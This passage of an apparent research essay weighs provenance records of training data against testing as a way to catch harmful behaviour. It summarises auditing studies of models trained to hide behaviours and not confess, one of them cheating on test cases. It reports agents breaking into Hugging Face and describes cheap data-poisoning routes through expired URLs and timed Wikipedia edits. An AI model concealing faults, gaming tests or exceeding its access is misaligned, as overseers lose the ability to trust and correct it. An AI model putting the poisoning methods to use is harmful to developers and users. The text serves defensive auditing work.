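In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of tools, none of which included the training data. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, each time making ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

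With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. A similar tool, which made the target write the user's side of conversations, reached 53.2%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal states helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

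The two successful tools are similar in some ways to reading the data. One group of models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the investigator made these models write the user's messages, the users they wrote said they worked there, much as the users in the training conversations had. That gave the investigator its hypothesis, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, though it had rarely done so through ordinary chat.

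The plain-text tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with success rates of 83% to 87%. A reviewer would have found the same answer by reading a few of those documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. On the hardest group of these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why useful tools often failed to help. The investigator did not use the version of the plain-text tool without the helper model in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another tool pushed the models towards honesty, but they then reported faults they didn't have, the investigator followed the false leads, and success fell to 22.3%. In one case, a tool that reads internal states correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions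 about puzzles and missed that the model was cheating on test cases.

An auditor could ignore or misread a provenance log in the same way. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that a lead from the data is most useful when the auditor can also test it quickly.

Newer tools have improved on some of these results. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained several hundred versions of Llama with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes such versions describe what they have learned. The add-on reached 59% on AuditBench's models, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the lead may be very small.

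The add-on never saw the training data, but on the cipher attacks its top five guesses included a correct description of the fault 57.8% of the time. It reported that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher, so a tester would still have had to work out how to trigger the fault. The rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10% when a behaviour was already in the model that the team used to build the add-on. A developer would face this problem if a new version of its model had inherited a behaviour from the previous one.

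Results also depend on how well the tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version of the honesty tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, in which a little further training on a small, fixed set of examples brings out hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The paper tests this approach only in controlled settings and doesn't yet compare it with other auditing methods.

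All of this favours the first position, since testers may come to need the data less. No published run of AuditBench appears to use a much stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 or to add the training data as a tool. Either would help show whether the data becomes more or less useful as auditors improve.

### From planted faults to accidental ones

The researchers in these studies put in almost all of the harmful behaviour on purpose, so the faults were strong enough to measure. Lamerton and Roger, like Sheshadri and colleagues, also told their auditors to look for something hidden. Egler and colleagues' auditor didn't know whether a model was harmful, which is closer to a developer's position. A fault that comes from usage data is more likely to be unintended, and it may be weaker and spread across many examples.

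*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental case in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset for teaching business skills, which turned out after the release to make the model more dishonest. The data looked like ordinary training material with no obvious connection to honesty, and its source gave no obvious warning either. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

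Ye and colleagues also tested how well readers can foresee such effects. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On 64 of these, machine learning researchers correctly predicted an effect in 63% of trials and a leading language model did so in 86%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The language models in Chen and colleagues' forecasting study did little better than chance after reading 100 examples, but the tasks were different enough that the two results needn't conflict. A developer could use a reader this good to write the auditor's list of things to test, though larger models weren't reliably better at the task.

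### From a small dataset to a company's logs

The datasets in Egler and colleagues' study ranged from ten examples to about 20,000, while a company may collect millions of conversations. The auditors could read the examples but had no record of who or what had produced them. The gain from 19.4% to 56.2% is therefore evidence for inspecting content alongside testing. It supports provenance review only to the extent that records of origin can give auditors equally good leads.

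Lamerton and Roger's figures illustrate how scale changes the problem. Suppose a reader like theirs catches 40% of planted conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In a million conversations, 100 of them planted, it would flag 40 planted ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. A person checking the flagged conversations would read about 500 for each planted one they found.

Now suppose the million conversations came from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and that ten of those accounts supplied all the planted conversations. If the developer has kept a code for each account, it can look only at accounts with four or more flagged conversations. About six of the ten bad accounts would qualify, along with about three honest ones. The checker would examine about nine accounts instead of 20,000 conversations. The account codes would make this possible without anyone having to judge a source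 suspicious in advance.

These numbers are invented, and they make the record look more useful than it would be. Harmless flags would tend to cluster by account, because the reader might flag every conversation a crime novelist has. An attacker who planted one conversation from each of 100 accounts would escape the count altogether, unless the log also showed that the accounts were opened on the same afternoon.

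## When does knowing where data came from change a release decision?

Account codes are worth keeping because they let a checker look at a few accounts instead of thousands of conversations. A developer can likewise judge any record of where training data came from by asking whether anything in it could change what she does.

Reading the log of where the training data came from might lead a developer to run a test she wouldn't otherwise have thought of, or to put less trust in one the model has passed. She might also leave some of the data out of training, or fix a fault at its source instead of covering it up. If she would do none of these things whatever the log contained, she has no safety reason to read it before a release.

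### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a new version on a batch of user ratings. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the batch installed a behaviour with a rare trigger, such as reckless advice about one blood disorder. She runs a general test that misses such a behaviour 93% of the time, like the random test of a million conversations. A harmless model always passes. If the new version passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, puts the chance that the behaviour is present at

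(0.01 × 0.93) ÷ (0.01 × 0.93 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.93%.

She has learned almost nothing. With a test that misses the behaviour only 0.1% of the time, the same formula gives about 0.001%.

She then opens the log and finds that 4,000 of the ratings came from an online forum for people with the disorder. Suppose such a source is 20 times more likely to appear if the behaviour is present than if it isn't. The odds after the general test were 0.0093 to 0.99, or about 0.0094. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of about 0.188, or a probability of about 16%.

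She now knows which topic to test. If the model has the behaviour, five conversations about the disorder would miss it only 0.24% of the time. If none of them shows the behaviour, the probability that the model has it falls to about 0.05%.

| What the developer knows | General test misses 93% | General test misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1% | 1% |
| The model passes the general test | 0.93% | 0.001% |
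| The log shows the suspicious source | 16% | 0.02% |
| The model passes five tests on the source's topic | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

Suppose that releasing the harmful behaviour is 100 times as bad as delaying the release, so she should wait whenever the probability of that behaviour is above 1%. With the weak test, she would have released the model at 0.93% without reading the log. After reading it, she stops and runs five more conversations, and can then release the model with much better reason. With the strong test, she releases the model at every step, so reading the log doesn't change her decision.

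The five extra conversations help only if the forum's topic is the trigger. If there is a one in five chance that the forum's members planted or taught something else, five clean results leave the probability at about 3.7%. She would then need to test more things, or get a version trained without the forum's ratings.

The ratio is 20 if suspicious sources appear in 40% of harmful batches and 2% of harmless ones, but nobody has measured such a ratio for real logs. If a nervous reviewer flags 20% of harmless batches and still flags 40% of harmful ones, the ratio falls to 2. Her warning then raises the probability that a batch is harmful only from 0.93% to 1.8%.

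A clean log is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one. With the 40% and 2% figures, finding nothing lowers the probability that a batch would install the behaviour from 0.93% to 0.57%. Of 1,000 batches that passed the general test, about nine would install the behaviour. The reviewer would flag about 24 batches, including four of those nine. The other five would be missed, so a provenance review that finds nothing is no reason to skip a test.

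She could have acted on much weaker suspicions before training. Leaving out 4,000 of several million ratings might lose a hundredth of a unit, in which case she should drop them if the chance that they are harmful is above 1 in 10,000. But the model would then no longer learn from the forum members' ratings, and people with the disorder have the most to gain from a model that answers their questions well.

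### Data that outsiders can write

A high ratio is most plausible when someone outside the company could have planted the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes a cheap way to plant data in datasets drawn from the web. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the content it points to. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses for an effective attack costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for a dataset called COYO-700M.

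Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a copy is made and have it distributed before anyone corrects it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have altered as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The people who compile the list can solve most of the problem with expired addresses by storing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Developers then recompute the hash of each file they download and discard any file that doesn't match. This works even if the attacker has made the replacement look harmless.

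Hash checks work less well for usage data. A company receives its users' ratings directly, so a hash can show that nobody has altered a rating since the company stored it. But the ratings from the 300 accounts opened on one afternoon would pass that check because nobody altered them, so the reviewer needs to know which accounts are linked.

Some of the agencies' other advice is also poorly suited to triggered behaviours. They suggest adding honest data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that to work. The agencies also write that a sudden, large change in performance is more likely to be an attack and a slow one more likely to be ordinary drift. An operator who waited for a sudden change would have missed the malicious ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, but a reviewer who looked at who sent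 the ratings might have caught them.

### Data that an earlier model wrote

A log entry showing that the previous version of the model wrote the replies has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because nearly every batch of usage data has such an entry. An entry showing that a model with a known fault wrote them is more informative.

A model that the company had since withdrawn wrote one in ten of the replies in the batch of 50,000 conversations. The developer could drop those 5,000 replies, or give the new model the tests that exposed the old one's fault. Reading the replies might not reveal the fault, as Cloud and colleagues found with number sequences. The NSA and its partners advise developers to track the data behind each of a model's ancestors.

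A company that reruns its tests for every past fault on every new version has less need for a log of where its training data came from, because it would test for the withdrawn model's fault anyway. The log still helps with faults discovered later. If the company learns in June that a model it released in January has been giving dangerous advice, it can use the log to find which later versions trained on that model's replies and test those first.

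### Test questions in the training data

A developer also needs to know whether the model trained on the test used to evaluate it. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies automatic checks that it never sees. The test was a standard measure of coding ability for 18 months. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

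The company had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In one, a bug in Django, the checks required a parameter named edit_only, which the bug report didn't explicitly mention. In its reasoning, the model correctly recalled that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 each problem with its original fix and had it prompt three models over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some of the problems. Given only one problem's identification number, Gemini produced the fix's new code and the line numbers where it belonged.

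Faulty checks made the leak worse. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the checks required details that the bug report didn't mention. In one case, they tried to load a function called get_annotation, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail, while a model that remembered the original fix would pass. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so programming skill alone could not have raised it much further.

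A leak in a coding test makes a model look more capable than it is, and a leak in a safety test would make it look safer than it is. In the worked example, the strong test brought the probability of a harmful behaviour down to 0.001%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the training data included the test conversations, and that a model trained on them behaves well in those conversations whatever it does elsewhere. A harmful model would then pass about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. The probability of the harmful behaviour after a pass would be about 0.1%, a hundred times higher, even though the model's score is the same. OpenAI gave this kind of warning about GPT-5.4, whose prompt injection tests shared data with its training.

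OpenAI found the leak by questioning models, without access to the training records behind Claude or Gemini, which is a point in favour of testing. But the method detects only what a model can be made to recite. OpenAI compares the problem to students who have seen an exam in advance and do better even if they haven't memorised the answers. A developer can check its own model more directly by searching the training data for the 500 bug reports and their fixes.

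Such a search still has to cover the right sources. OpenAI recommends that developers filter out files containing canary strings, distinctive markers that test makers add to their tests for this purpose. Django's release notes contained part of an answer, but they would have no such marker because the project wrote them for its users. To see the risk, someone has to know that both the test and the training data drew on Django.

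Usage data can also leak test questions into training data. If researchers run a benchmark through a chat product that trains on its conversations, the questions enter the log. Someone reading individual conversations might see ordinary requests for help with code, but someone checking the log by account would see one account sending 500 bug reports in an afternoon.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Better records of where training data came from would not fix those tasks.

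### Finding and removing a fault

After a fault like the goblins has appeared, the developer can use the log to clean up.

For this, the log has to record which batches each version of the model trained on, as well as who wrote each example. Suppose a company learns in June that the 300 accounts have been sending planted ratings since March. Deleting the ratings won't change a model that has already learned from them. The company has to go back to the last version that trained without them and repeat the later training on the remaining data. If it can't tell which version that was, it has to guess, and a wrong guess would either keep the fault or discard months of good work.

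The NSA and its partners recommend keeping records of where data came from in an append-only ledger. Staff store each lasting change to the data as a new entry and can't alter or delete old entries without leaving evidence. The ledger carries a digital certificate, which the developer checks at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database. A developer who follows this advice has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result, which is necessary if the records are to affect releases.

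Fast release cycles make the cleanup harder. A fault from one bad source could pass through up to 33 versions of Cursor's Composer in a week, even after the source is gone. Developers could identify all the affected versions from the log, but removing everything those versions produced might mean deleting the week's data.

### Where a record adds little

The right-hand column of the table covers most of the faults that users complain about. If a behaviour is common and testers know how to score it, they will find it in a few thousand conversations, and no plausible entry in a log of data sources would change the result much. GPT-4o's flattery was this kind of fault. When most people's honest ratings encourage a harmful behaviour, a reviewer can learn little about it from the data's origin.

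Records add nothing if nobody acts on them. OpenAI released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and a worrying line in a log would have been easier to ignore than a colleague. Frequent releases also leave little time to act. At 33 releases a week and the invented rates above, Cursor would find a suspicious batch about every nine days if it reviewed them all. It could investigate that many, but the next version would be ready in five hours. Cursor might do better to set a rule beforehand, such as automatically dropping ratings from any group of accounts that opened on the same day and sent more than 1% of the total. This would sometimes drop honest users' ratings, but with little harm to the model.

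When most conversations in a dataset contain text pasted from other chatbots, even an accurate log of where the text came from wouldn't distinguish a harmful batch from a harmless one, because their histories would look similar. The NSA and its partners accept this limitation for automatically crawled web pages, which have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. They suggest relying on agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer might use an image's caption only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would have to alter them all.

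The same idea could protect ratings. A developer might train only on preferences that appear across many unrelated accounts, which would weaken an attack from a few hundred linked ones. This filter wouldn't stop a model from learning to encourage gamblers, because the 2% who want permission to keep gambling are unrelated people with genuine preferences.

### What the records cost

If each record of an example's origin takes 200 bytes, the records for 10 million examples take up only 2 gigabytes. It is harder to keep each record attached to its example while software filters, merges and rewrites the data, and to pay people to investigate what they find. How much the records would help is uncertain, because Egler and colleagues' auditors read the data's content but had no record of its origin.

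Privacy is the more serious objection. The most useful label in the worked example says that the ratings came from a forum for people with a blood disorder, which is also health information about the people who sent them. A company can replace names with random codes, but under European law a code that the company can link back to a person is still personal data. People also delete their conversations, which conflicts with a ledger that nobody may delete from. One compromise is to store the conversations elsewhere and keep only a code and a hash in the ledger. After a deletion, a reviewer could no longer read the conversations but could still count how many ratings came from linked accounts.

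The NSA and its partners recommend techniques for protecting privacy alongside their ledger, but some of these make the ledger less useful. In federated learning, the data stays on separate machines and the developer receives only what each machine's model has learned, so it cannot inspect the examples or group them by source. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no one person's data much affects the result. This would also limit the damage from a single malicious account, though less so from 300 accounts working together. The agencies warn that the noise can make the model less accurate and that the computing power such techniques require may limit their use.

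### Current rules and policies

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring provenance records by law. The European Commission's *Article 10*, as it stood at the end of July 2026, covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers' management of training, validation and testing data must cover the data's origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That description fits a system that trains on its own usage data. However, amendments passed in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

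A general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system in itself, but the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires its maker to produce technical documentation, in as much detail as suits the model's size and risk. This must cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained and selected it. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's (2025) code of practice explains how companies that sign the code can meet these duties towards regulators and businesses that build on their models. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the form for it in July 2025. Regulators can use these documents to check on a company, but a provider could complete them all without ever tracing a suspicious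 batch of ratings.

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is more specific about usage data. The agencies recommend verification and validation each time new data or user feedback goes into a model, and handling that feedback as securely as the original training data. They therefore want both testing and records. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

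AI developers' policies lean more towards testing and containment. OpenAI's September 2026 post on training called the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express, the guidelines in the post cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. They include blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and a rule that automated graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning. These are useful controls on training, but the proposed dataset checks concern quality and content, and none of the measures the newspaper describes is a review of who supplied the data.

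In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it believes frontier models should train without live internet access. The internet restriction is meant for containment, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It may also help with provenance, because a model that can't reach the internet during training can't pick up text that a stranger planted there. The restriction doesn't affect the ratings and conversations that OpenAI gathers from its users beforehand.
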